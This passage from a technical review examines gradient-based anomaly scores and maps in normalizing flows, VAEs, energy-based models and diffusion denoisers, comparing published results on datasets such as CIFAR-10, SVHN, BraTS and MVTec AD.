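| Training → abnormal images | Likelihood | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.415 | 0.669 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.995 | 0.921 |
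| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.972 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 1.000 | 0.975 |

The likelihood was better on five of the six pairs, although on SVHN against CelebA the difference was only 0.0001. The gradient was clearly better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the likelihood missed more than half of the abnormal images. The gradient therefore helps indicate whether an image is abnormal. The test averages over all pixels, so it would give the same result if the large values were in the wrong places. *Improving Normalizing Flows With the Approximate Mass for Out of Distribution Detection* (Chali, 2023) discusses a related whole-image score, the Euclidean norm of the gradient.

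The next test compared the gradients inside correct and incorrect boxes on the COCO validation images. A predicted box counted as correct if it had the right label and its intersection with the true box covered at least half of their combined area. Incorrect boxes included the true boxes of objects that the detector had missed. The average gradient was 0.445 in correct boxes and 0.564 in incorrect ones with the YOLOv4 detector, and 0.766 and 0.951 with the Faster R-CNN detector.

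Gradients were thus about 20% smaller where detection succeeded. The paper does not report how much they varied between boxes, so it is unclear how well the gradient would predict an individual error. The validation images also come from the same collection as the training images, so the test links gradients to difficult objects more than to abnormal regions. Small or crowded objects could have both larger gradients and more errors.

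#### The tabletop experiment

The robot experiment used a cluttered table in a dark room, with a strong lamp in the middle pointing upwards. The table held eight objects that YOLOv4 can recognise: an apple, a banana, a book, a cup, a fork, a computer mouse, scissors and a spoon. A robot arm moved its camera to 83 random positions above the table and took pictures with four kinds of settings at each. A detection counted as correct if YOLOv4 gave the right label at the object's known position.

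| Camera settings | Correct detections | Average per view |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 45 | 0.54 |
| Automatic exposure and white balance | 42 | 0.51 |
| Highest whole-image likelihood | 71 | 0.86 |
| Lowest gradient in the boxes | 114 | 1.37 |

The reported 60% higher success rate is a relative improvement over tuning by the likelihood, from 71 detections to 114. If each object counts once per view, there were 664 chances to detect one, and the success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, from 10.7% to 17.2%. The increase over the default settings was about 150%.

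The gradient method did best on all six objects that any method detected. Forks accounted for 45 of its 114 detections, and no method found the apple or the mouse, which stood near the lamp. The consistency across objects makes a chance result less likely, but all the views showed the same table, and the paper gives no confidence interval.

In what the paper calls a picking experiment, "success" means that YOLOv4 recognised an object in the right place, and the paper does not score any attempts to grasp one. It also does not report false detections, so the settings that found more objects may have produced more wrong boxes.

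The 60% measures how useful the score is for choosing camera settings, and gives little information about how precisely it locates abnormal regions. The experiment has no masks of abnormal pixels to compare the maps with. A map could help choose an exposure without marking the boundaries of the badly lit areas, and even an accurate map would not help if no setting made an object visible.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gradient, because the new method both uses gradients instead of likelihoods and concentrates on the detector's boxes instead of the whole image. Tuning by the average gradient over the whole image, or by the likelihood of cropped boxes, would have helped to separate the two effects, but the experiment included neither. YOLOv4's own confidence in its boxes would have been another useful baseline, because the new method already relies on the detector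 to choose the region.

The objective may also have a weakness, because it averages over the boxes and so does not reward finding more objects. If YOLOv4 proposes new boxes for each setting, as the description suggests, a setting that reveals one clear object could score better than one that reveals five less clear objects. The method still found more objects overall, so this problem did not outweigh its benefits here. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues suggest tuning the camera separately for each object.

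### Follow-up work in 2026

The thesis reports that when the robot used the whole-image likelihood, the search often chose images in which only the lamp was visible. Kristoffersson Lind suggests that the dark scene was so unlike COCO that the flow gave every setting a low likelihood, and their ranking was no longer very meaningful. In many of the pictures, some objects were clearly visible and might have looked normal on their own, which led to the idea of a local score.

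This explanation differs from the paper's argument that no exposure suits the entire image. If the flow is unreliable on the whole scene, its gradients may be unreliable too, because they come from the same likelihood. If the problem is a conflict between bright and dark areas, restricting the score to boxes should help. The improvement with gradients fits the second explanation better, but the experiment does not rule out the first. Even inside a box, the gradient can depend on the rest of the image, because it is a derivative of the joint likelihood of all the features, not of a separate likelihood for that region.

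According to the thesis, one forward and one backward pass give the score of any number of regions in a picture, but the search needs about 200 pictures, and the robot has to stop while the camera takes them. Continuous adjustment would be harder because the lighting could change during the search. The method has been tried only on object detection, and the thesis does not compare flows with other models for this purpose.

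Kristoffersson Lind mainly criticizes the camera work for considering only how unfamiliar an image is. A familiar image can still be ambiguous, for example when two classes look alike. *GPify* (Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger, 2026) covers both kinds of uncertainty by combining a flow's likelihood with a classifier's softmax probability, the usual measure of the classifier's confidence. The thesis recommends this combined score for future camera experiments. However, GPify gives one confidence value per input, so tuning a camera with it for particular objects would again require a way to divide the score among regions.

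## Gradient maps in variational autoencoders and energy-based models

VAEs and energy-based models also give gradient maps, although a VAE provides only a lower bound on the likelihood and an energy-based model leaves out the normalising constant. VAEs are a useful test case because they offer a simpler map, the difference between an image and its reconstruction. The gradient is worth computing only if it locates abnormal regions better than this difference does.

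### Maps from the two terms of the bound

The ELBO is a reconstruction term minus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian with fixed variance, the reconstruction term depends only on the squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x̂, summed over pixels. Each pixel's contribution, (x_j − x̂_j)², can therefore serve directly as the anomaly score of pixel j. The score works only if the model reproduces normal regions well and fails to reproduce abnormal ones.

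Both conditions depend on the number of latent variables. In *Unsupervised anomaly localization using VAE and beta-VAE*, Zhou, Deng and Wu (2020) show a VAE with 256 latent variables reproducing a brain tumour, while one with 32 blurs healthy tissue. A small defect can also spoil the reconstruction of intact areas. *Iterative Energy-Based Projection on a Normal Data Manifold for Anomaly Localization* (Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a picture of a regular grid. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) found in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* that a detector based on reconstruction differences often flagged images for wrong or misleading reasons.

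The KL divergence has no such map because it is a sum over latent variables. If the encoder gives latent variable k the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, then

KL = ½ Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − log σ_k²)

*Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2018) suggests that medical imaging researchers had neglected density-based scores because these do not directly rate pixels. Differentiating with respect to the image solves this problem:

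∂KL/∂x_j = Σ_k [μ_k ∂μ_k/∂x_j + (σ_k − 1/σ_k) ∂σ_k/∂x_j]

A pixel gets a large value if it strongly affects latent variables whose means are far from zero, much as in the first term of a flow's gradient.

The reconstruction term has a gradient too. Let r = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error, and treat the VAE as an ordinary function from x to x̂ by ignoring the random sampling of z. The derivative of ½‖r‖² is then

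r_j − Σ_i r_i ∂x̂_i/∂x_j

The first part of the gradient is the pixel's own error. The second measures how changing the pixel would alter the reconstruction of the whole image. In a linear autoencoder that projects images orthogonally onto a subspace, as principal component analysis does, the second part is zero and the gradient equals the error. Any advantage of the gradient over the error must therefore come from how a real VAE differs from such a projection, or from later processing such as smoothing.

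### Results on brain scans and manufactured parts

Zimmerer, Petersen and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for the Score*, trained a VAE on 1,092 MRI scans from the Human Connectome Project, whose participants are healthy. They tested it on BraTS2017, a set of scans with annotated brain tumours. Zhou and colleagues later ran a similar test on BraTS2018, and Dehaene and colleagues compared the same kinds of map on MVTec AD. The table gives pixel-level AUROCs, with averages over the 15 categories for MVTec AD:

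| Pixel score | BraTS2017, 1,024 latent variables | BraTS2018, 64 latent variables | BraTS2018, 256 latent variables | MVTec AD, 100 latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.781 |
| Gradient of reconstruction term | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.871 | – |
| Gradient of KL term | 0.939 | 0.809 | 0.853 | 0.597 |
| Gradient of whole bound | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.734 |
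| KL gradient × reconstruction error | – | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.783 |

On BraTS2017, the KL gradient and the gradient of the whole bound tied for the best result. The gradient maps needed smoothing to remove checkerboard patterns left by the convolutions, and this smoothing explains part of their advantage. Smoothing the reconstruction error raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.843, closing about a third of the gap to the reconstruction gradient's 0.894.

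Zimmerer, Isensee and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders*, then varied the number of latent variables, the decoder's standard deviation and the image size, training five times for each setting. They also introduced the product in the last row of the table, multiplying the two terms because their sizes differ by several orders of magnitude. In most settings, the KL gradient and the product located BraTS2017 tumours best, with AUROCs above 0.9 in the strongest cases, and reconstruction error alone did worse. They argue that this robustness matters because choosing the best settings for reconstruction error requires annotated tumours, which an unsupervised method should not need.

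Zhou and colleagues copied that study's architecture but got a different ranking. The reconstruction gradient was best at every latent size, and the product was worse than plain reconstruction error. They also tried beta-VAEs, which multiply the KL term by a factor β during training. As β rose from 0.1 to 10, the reconstruction gradient stayed between 0.899 and 0.905, while the product fell from 0.810 to 0.749. A logistic regression on the reconstruction error and both gradients, fitted on 10% of the test data, reached 0.903, no improvement on the reconstruction gradient's 0.905.

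The gradient of the whole bound, which is the sum of the two separate gradients, may help explain the disagreement. It scored the same as the KL gradient on BraTS2017 but the same as the reconstruction gradient on BraTS2018, so different terms probably dominated the sum in the two experiments. Training length may have contributed, since Zhou and colleagues trained for 500 epochs and the first BraTS2017 experiment used 60. On MVTec AD the KL gradient scored close to chance, and for screws it scored below chance, at 0.412.

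A map can also have a high AUROC on tumours and still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 2% of pixels are abnormal and a map flags 90% of them, along with 10% of normal pixels. In 1,000 pixels, it flags 18 abnormal and 98 normal ones, so only 16% of flagged pixels are abnormal. The Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, is then 0.26. In their study of many settings, Zimmerer and colleagues report a Dice score of 0.36 with default settings and 0.44 after tuning. They quote 0.42 for a VAE with reconstruction error on an older version of BraTS, and 0.72 and 0.75 for two methods designed with knowledge of brain tumours.

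*Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) reports this conflict between measures. For a context-encoding VAE, which also learns to fill in missing patches, switching from reconstruction error to the gradient raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.889, but average precision fell from 0.226 to 0.154 and the best Dice score from 0.316 to 0.265. The gradient ranked typical abnormal pixels higher but probably also gave some normal pixels very high values, which lower precision most.

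### Following the gradient to a normal image

A single gradient describes only the slope at the image itself. Dehaene and colleagues argue that the useful information lies along the whole path from the abnormal image to a normal one. Their method keeps the trained autoencoder fixed and repeatedly changes the image to lower an energy:

E(x_t) = L_r(x_t) + λ‖x_t − x₀‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t − α∇E(x_t)

Here x₀ is the original image, L_r is the reconstruction loss and α is the step size. The first term favours images that the autoencoder reproduces well. The second penalises changes in a way that favours altering only a few pixels. The search can stop when the loss falls below the lowest value on the training images. Comparing the original image with the final one then gives the anomaly map.

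The search starts from the original, so it keeps fine detail that a decoder would blur. It may also help with wide anomalies. In the previous section's row of correlated pixels, a block of unusual brightness had large gradients only at its edges. Repeated steps would change the edges first, and the pixels just inside would then differ from their neighbours and have larger gradients.

Dehaene and colleagues speed up the search by multiplying the gradient at each pixel by that pixel's squared reconstruction error, so that poorly reconstructed pixels change fastest. On the grid category, this reached the same accuracy in far fewer steps.

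Across four kinds of autoencoder and all 15 MVTec AD categories, the method improved pixel-level AUROC over plain reconstruction by an average of 9.52% and a median of 4.33% in relative terms. AUROC fell in five of the 60 cases, three of them on screws. For the standard VAE, the average AUROC over categories rose from 0.829 to 0.893.

The best single-gradient map, which multiplied the gradient of the whole bound by the reconstruction error, averaged 0.795. Comparing this with the projection method's result overstates the benefit of repeated steps, because the projection method compares images with DSSIM, a measure of structural difference between small windows, whereas the single-gradient map uses squared error. Changing the measure alone raises plain reconstruction from 0.781 to 0.829, and the projection adds the remaining 0.064.

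The gain from projection nearly disappeared on brain scans. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.861 with projection and 0.856 without it, both below the reconstruction gradient's 0.900. In their examples, projection corrected only part of the poorly reconstructed healthy tissue, and they suspect that the VAE had not modelled normal brains well enough. A search guided by an inaccurate model can reach an image that the model reproduces well but that still differs from the patient's healthy anatomy.

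*F2PAD* (2024) applies a similar idea to detectors that work on features from a neural network. It treats the input image as the sum of a normal image and an anomaly, and estimates both by optimisation. The anomaly has the same resolution as the input image, so the method does not need to enlarge a coarse feature map.

### Standardising the gradient at each position

*Energy-Based Anomaly Detection and Localization* uses a separate energy-based model for each MVTec AD category, trained on photographs reduced to 128×128 pixels.

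Because the raw gradients −∇E(x) can also be large on intact parts, the method computes them for the training images and records the mean μ_k(j) and standard deviation σ_k(j) at every pixel position j in colour channel k. For a new image with gradient g_k(j), the standardised value is

l_k(j) = (g_k(j) − μ_k(j)) / σ_k(j)

The anomaly score of a pixel combines the sizes of these values over the colour channels. Suppose the gradient has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 at the edge of an object but 0.5 in the background. A gradient of 3 is then ordinary at the edge, where it is 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, but highly unusual in the background, where it is 6 standard deviations away.

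Averaged over the 15 categories, standardising raised the pixel-level AUROC from 0.66 to 0.71. Some of the results were:

| Category | Raw gradient | Standardised gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Leather | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Capsule | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Carpet | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grid | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Zipper | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Toothbrush | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Nine categories improved, two stayed the same and four got worse. Leather accounts for about 60% of the total gain, which is odd because leather has no parts at fixed positions. Its improvement may instead come from correcting differences between colour channels or effects near the image border. A whole-image score computed from the maps improved from 0.69 to 0.72.

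Even the standardised maps did worse than the reconstruction error of a simple autoencoder, whose published results on the same categories average 0.82. The energy-based model was hard to train, so this result is limited evidence about gradients in general. Standardising also cannot detect a flat abnormal region whose gradient is near zero if the mean gradient at that position is zero. For objects, it requires the same part to appear at the same position in every photograph.

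*Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) normalises gradients within each map before averaging maps from several anomaly scores. This puts the maps on a common scale but does not account for positions where normal images usually have large gradients. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (2024) computes an energy at each location in a 14×14 feature grid, so its maps do not use gradients.

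### The dispute over attention maps

Attention maps use gradients inside the encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, adapted Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image influence a classifier. They add up the latent means to get a number s and compute its gradient with respect to the feature maps A_k of a convolutional layer. Averaging the gradient over the T positions p gives one weight per feature map, and the attention map M is a weighted sum:

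α_k = (1/T) Σ_p ∂s/∂A_k(p)

M = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Liu and colleagues' gradient maps use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They expect an anomaly to produce unusual latent values and therefore a strong response in the map. On UCSD Ped1, video of a walkway where cars and bicycles count as abnormal, the maps reached a pixel-level AUROC of 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the layer. Using the difference between input and reconstruction instead gave 0.86.

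However, the derivative of s gives every latent variable the same weight, whether its value is ordinary or extreme. The KL gradient weights each latent mean by its distance from zero, so it is more clearly linked to abnormality.

Venkataramanan, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Guided Anomaly Localization in Images*, expect the opposite pattern. They reason that a model trained on normal images should attend to normal regions, and they strengthen this tendency with an extra training loss, the average of 1 − A(p) over all positions p in an attention map A with values from 0 to 1. The loss is zero when A is 1 everywhere in the normal image. At test time they invert the map, so low attention indicates an anomaly.

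On MVTec AD, the inverted maps had an average intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area) of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for Liu and colleagues' maps. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.89 and 0.86. In an ablation, the extra loss raised the intersection over union from 0.33 to 0.47. The two expectations are partly compatible, because Venkataramanan and colleagues train their model to produce high attention on normal regions and Liu and colleagues do not.

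Silva-Rodríguez, Naranjo and Dolz (2022), in *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation*, investigated the conflict on BraTS 2019 scans by comparing Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary VAE with the plain average of the same feature maps, which uses no gradients. They found a correlation of 0.98 between the two and concluded that the gradients mainly rescaled the activations and did not help separate normal from abnormal tissue.

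Abnormal regions had larger activations in their experiments, as Liu and colleagues expected. Without any extra training loss, the Grad-CAM maps had an average precision of 0.312, compared with 0.273 for reconstruction error and 0.056 for Venkataramanan and colleagues' method. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues then trained a VAE to spread its activations evenly over healthy brain tissue and used the activations alone as the map. This raised average precision from 0.746 in their earlier version with gradients to 0.850. The new version also used a different training constraint, so the gain does not come only from removing the gradients.

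The larger activations may simply reflect brightness, since tumours are usually bright in FLAIR, the type of MRI scan in this experiment. Adjusting the contrast of each scan and thresholding its brightness, with no generative model, gave an average precision of 0.725. The attention maps also worked best in the encoder's first block, where features remain close to the original pixels. In a validation test of the version with gradients, average precision fell from 0.728 in the first block to 0.105 in the fourth. A dark lesion could therefore produce smaller activations instead of larger ones.

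### What remains of the gradient's role

The correlation of 0.98 undermines the claim that gradients locate anomalies in VAE attention maps. The formula already makes this claim doubtful because averaging removes the gradient's spatial information, as in DifferNet, so α_k is the same at every position. The activations determine where the map is bright. The gradients can only change how much each feature map contributes, and in this VAE they hardly did so.

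The result does not apply to gradients with respect to the image, which have a separate value at every pixel. The evidence on these gradients comes from brain scans and MVTec AD, and it is mixed. Tumours tend to be bright on the T2 scans used in the BraTS2017 and BraTS2018 experiments, which did not include a brightness threshold as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gradients' success there depends on detecting abnormal anatomy.

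Gradient weights can be useful in other networks. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) tested four convolutional networks trained to classify defects, and Grad-CAM had a higher pixel-level AUROC than raw activation maps in all four. A classifier relies on some features much more than others, so the weights can select the relevant ones. A VAE's encoder, however, has to retain whatever the decoder uses to reconstruct the image.

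*InFeR* (2025), a system for robots that navigate by camera, applies Grad-CAM to the KL divergence of its encoder. This makes unusual latent means contribute more than ordinary ones, which corrects the equal weighting in Liu and colleagues' sum. But Grad-CAM still averages the gradients over positions, so the location comes from the activations.

*Generative Latent Alignment for Interpretable Radar Based Occupancy Detection* (2026) shows that an attention map can depend on more than the strength of the input signal. Its VAE learns to match radar images with text descriptions, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the signal from a person in the room. With random text prompts, the VAE still reconstructed the coarse radar pattern, but the maps became almost uniform. This change could come from the activations as well as the gradients, because the text also influences the encoder during training.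 *Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes its own Grad-CAM maps as qualitative indicators, not precise outlines of lesions.

*ReFP-AD* (2026) provides a closer test of energy gradients. A flow first transforms the features of each image patch into a vector u, and the anomaly score of the patch is ‖∇E(u)‖, the size of the energy's gradient. In an ablation, the length of u alone was a strong baseline, although the energy model helped on difficult categories. For a standard Gaussian, E(u) = ½‖u‖² apart from a constant, so the gradient's size is the length of u. The gradient can therefore add less to this baseline as the flow brings normal patches closer to a standard Gaussian.

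*Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026) still uses reconstruction to make anomaly maps for medical images. Its maps have no gradient term and add the squared reconstruction error to a difference between neural-network features of the image and its reconstruction.

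## Gradients reduced to one number per image

A gradient could improve on the likelihood because it has an entry for every pixel, or because it measures something the likelihood doesn't. A gradient map may benefit from both, which makes their effects hard to separate. Several methods, however, compute gradients but return only one number per image. If these methods detect abnormal images that the likelihood misses, it can't be because they show where the abnormality is.

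### The norm of the input gradient

The simplest of these scores is the length of the score function:

m(x) = ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇ₓ p(x)‖ / p(x)

Will Grathwohl and colleagues introduced this score in 2020 under the name "approximate mass". They argued that a flow can assign an abnormal image a high density even when the region around it contains little probability. The density then changes abruptly near the image, so the gradient should be large. A large value therefore indicates an abnormal image, even though the name suggests the opposite.

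For a Gaussian, m(x) and the likelihood rank images differently only when the variances are unequal. Let λᵢ be the variance of normal images along the i-th principal direction, and cᵢ the deviation of an image from the mean along it. Then, apart from a constant,

−log p(x) = ½ Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ

m(x)² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ²

The extra division by λᵢ gives more weight to directions in which normal images barely vary, which in photographs are mostly fine detail. A smooth image has little fine detail, so its gradient is small, and the norm should show the likelihood paradox more strongly than the likelihood does.

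In 2023 Chali observed this reversal in a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10. After 60 epochs, SVHN images had larger gradients than CIFAR-10 images, as intended. By epoch 100 the order had reversed, and the final AUROC was 0.0008. Chali attributes this to overfitting, which raises the density faster at the training images than at the points around them and so steepens the gradient there.

The gradient norm thus separated the two datasets almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. With Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the same kind of training gave 0.977 in the intended direction. As with the likelihood, reversing the sign would therefore correct the first pair but make the second wrong.

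Chali tries to fix the direction during training by adding the norm to the objective:

minimise over θ: −log p_θ(x) + α ‖∇ₓ log p_θ(x)‖

The best value of α was 2. The penalty flattens the density around normal images but requires a second backward pass in every training step. The AUROC rose to 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 0.970 over six sets of abnormal images, including textures, traffic signs and wildlife photographs.

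The penalty does not guarantee that the score ranks normal and abnormal images in the right order. When Chali trained the flow on a single MNIST digit and treated the other nine as abnormal, the AUROC was 0.969 when the training digit was zero but 0.064 when it was one, and the average was 0.752. GradCon, which compares the direction of a VAE's parameter gradients with their average direction in training, averaged 0.973. On single classes of CIFAR-10, the flow scored 0.761 and GradCon 0.664. Chali concludes that the input gradient responds more to low-level features than to content.

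### Norms at several noise levels

A detector can avoid choosing a sign if it learns which gradient norms are usual and flags any departure from them. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a method called MSMA. As in a diffusion model, one network estimates the score function s(x, σ) at each noise level σ. For L noise levels, each image then has a vector of L norms:

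v(x) = (‖s(x, σ₁)‖, …, ‖s(x, σ_L)‖)

A second model learns how these vectors are distributed for normal images. Mahmood and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians, a normalizing flow and a nearest-neighbour search. An image gets a high anomaly score if its vector is unusual, whether the norms are too large or too small.

They use a one-dimensional example to explain why several noise levels are needed. Normal data lie around 10, some outliers lie in a low-density region around 30, and others sit on a small separate peak at 50. The gradient is zero at the top of that peak. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 only flattens the peak. With a standard deviation of 20, enough density from the normal data reaches 50 to produce a gradient pointing towards the normal data. But that much noise makes it hard to distinguish normal points from outliers just beyond them.

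The Gaussian formula shows what each noise level measures. Blurring adds σ² to every variance, so

‖s(x, σ)‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/(λᵢ + σ²)²

Suppose coarse structure has variance 100 and fine detail has variance 0.01. For a typical normal image without noise, the coarse direction contributes 0.01 to the squared norm and the fine direction contributes 100. Tripling the coarse deviation adds only 0.08 to this total of about 100. With σ² = 10, the contributions are 0.0083 and 0.0001, and tripling the coarse deviation multiplies the total by about nine. The norm therefore reflects mainly fine detail at low noise levels and mainly coarse structure at high ones.

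The experiments fit this account. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the norm at the lowest noise level was high for CIFAR-10 images but about the same for MNIST digits as for clothing. Using ten noise levels together separated the digits better. With SVHN as the normal data, Mahmood and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 against both LSUN and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Plain likelihood already works well when SVHN is the normal data, which makes this result less impressive. They also report good separation in the harder case, where CIFAR-10 is normal and SVHN is abnormal. They used the same range of noise levels in all their experiments, so the results do not depend on tuning the range for each dataset.

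*Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2023) extends the method from photographs to categorical data, including the masks that a segmentation network produces. The masks that the method ranked as most anomalous contained clear errors.

### Gradients with respect to the parameters

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, differentiate the log-likelihood with respect to the network's parameters θ instead of the pixels:

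g(x) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x)

This vector describes how one training step on the image x would change the network. The idea comes from linear regression, where adding an outlier shifts the fitted line more than adding an ordinary point.

Unlike the likelihood, g(x) does not depend on how the image is encoded. If an invertible function T converts the image to another format, t = T(x), then

log p_θ(t) = log p_θ(x) − log |det ∂T/∂x|

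The last term varies from image to image but does not contain θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero. Dauncey and colleagues converted the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, and the term ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original Glow experiment was 1.075, so a change of colour format could reverse the ranking of some images. The term does depend on x, so it affects the input gradient.

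The length of g(x) is a poor score because a few layers have far larger gradients than the rest. A standard correction uses the Fisher information matrix F, the average of g gᵀ over the model's own samples:

‖g(x)‖²_F = g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x)

Multiplying by F⁻¹ reduces the weight of parameters whose gradients are usually large. However, the Glow in these experiments has about 44 million parameters, and storing F would take about 7,700 terabytes. In the parts of F that Dauncey and colleagues computed, the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. They therefore treat F as a multiple of the identity matrix within each layer and ignore the links between layers. That leaves one number per layer:

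f_j(x) = ‖∇_{θ_j} log p_θ(x)‖²

For each layer they fit a Gaussian with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j to log f_j on held-out normal images. Apart from a constant, the anomaly score is

S(x) = Σ_j (log f_j(x) − μ_j)² / (2σ_j²)

Like MSMA, this score flags unusually small gradients as well as large ones, although the regression analogy predicts only large ones.

The comparison covered all 20 ordered pairs of five datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. For diffusion models, the method used only the likelihood of the final denoising step, because the full bound took about a minute per image. The table gives AUROCs for single images:

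| Training → abnormal images | Glow, typicality | Glow, Fisher-based | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, Fisher-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.341 | 0.566 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| GTSRB → SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.466 | 0.853 |
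| Average of all 20 pairs | 0.726 | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.726 |

With Glow, the Fisher-based score beat the typicality test on 17 dataset pairs. With diffusion models it did better on only ten, and its performance on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was close to chance, although the typicality test worked well there. Each method can therefore detect differences that the other misses. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits more because it has 1,353 layers, compared with 276 in the diffusion model. Scoring images in batches of five from the same source improved the Fisher-based results considerably. With Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA rose from 0.516 to 0.953, while that of the typicality test remained below 0.5.

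None of this advantage can come from location in the image. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, and that filter's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all positions, which removes location before the method computes any norm.

### When reconstruction error favours abnormal images

Diffusion models give another way to use gradients. Add noise to an image, x_t = x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and let D(x_t) be the network's estimate of the clean image. For an optimal denoiser,

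D(x_t) = x_t + σ² ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The denoiser's correction is thus the score function multiplied by σ². The reconstruction error ‖x − D(x_t)‖² measures how well this correction removes the noise, and it should be larger for abnormal images.

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *EigenScore* that this must be so on average, because a denoiser trained on normal images cannot beat one trained on the abnormal images when both process abnormal images. The premise is true, but it compares two denoisers on the same images, whereas a detector compares one denoiser's errors on two kinds of image.

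Shoushtari is also a co-author of a later paper that shows why the expected order can fail. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, split the average error on abnormal images minus that on normal ones into two parts:

Δ(σ) = B(σ) + σ⁴ E_q[‖∇ log p_t(x_t) − ∇ log q_t(x_t)‖²]

Here p_t and q_t are the densities of noisy normal and abnormal images, and E_q averages over noisy abnormal images. The squared term is the extra error from using the normal-image denoiser on abnormal images, and it is never negative. B(σ) compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own optimal denoiser. If the abnormal images are much easier to denoise, B(σ) is negative and can outweigh the squared term.

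This happens with the house-number images in SVHN. Javid and colleagues trained a separate denoiser on SVHN to estimate both terms for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The extra error from using a CIFAR denoiser on SVHN offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage. Reconstruction error alone gave AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122 on these pairs, so the likelihood paradox also occurs with this score.

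#### The two-sheet example

Suppose normal points lie on two parallel sheets, at heights +1 and −1, and abnormal points lie between them at height 0. Given a noisy height h, the optimal denoiser for the normal points predicts the height tanh(h/σ²).

With heavy noise, the model can't distinguish which sheet a point came from, so it predicts a height near 0. The squared error is then about 1 for normal points and about 0 for abnormal ones. With little noise, the model returns normal points to the correct sheet and moves abnormal points to one of the sheets, so abnormal points have larger errors, as expected.

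The denoiser's average uncertainty, by contrast, is higher for abnormal points than for normal ones at every noise level. Given h, the variance of the true height under the normal distribution is 1 − tanh²(h/σ²). This variance is largest at h = 0, and noisy abnormal points fall near 0 more often than noisy normal ones.

This depends on where the abnormal points lie. If they were at height 3, outside both sheets, they would have lower variance than normal points, and a score that treats high variance as abnormal would fail. Reconstruction error would work there, since the denoiser never predicts a height above 1 and the squared error is therefore at least 4. The example supports combining the two measures more than it supports replacing one with the other.

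### How DUO measures and combines the two signals

The uncertainty is available from the denoiser's derivatives. For an optimal denoiser, the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one is

Cov(x | x_t) = σ² ∂D/∂x_t = σ² (I + σ² ∇² log p_t(x_t))

EigenScore sums the largest eigenvalues of this matrix at each of several noise levels, standardises each sum against normal images, and adds the results. It therefore uses second derivatives of the log-density, whereas approximate mass and MSMA use first derivatives.

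DUO measures the same kind of sensitivity at an intermediate layer φ of the denoiser instead of at its output. Later layers can weaken or cancel the response. In the SVHN tests, sensitivity at the best intermediate layers was higher for abnormal images, while sensitivity at the output was about the same or lower. DUO works as follows:

1. It adds noise to the image and records the reconstruction error.
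2. It moves the noisy image a distance δ = 0.1 forwards and backwards along each of 32 random directions v_j and measures the response of the layer, r_j = [φ(x_t + δv_j) − φ(x_t − δv_j)] / 2δ.
3. It adds the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (1/32) Σ_j r_j r_jᵀ. This sum is large if a few patterns in the layer react strongly to small changes in the image.
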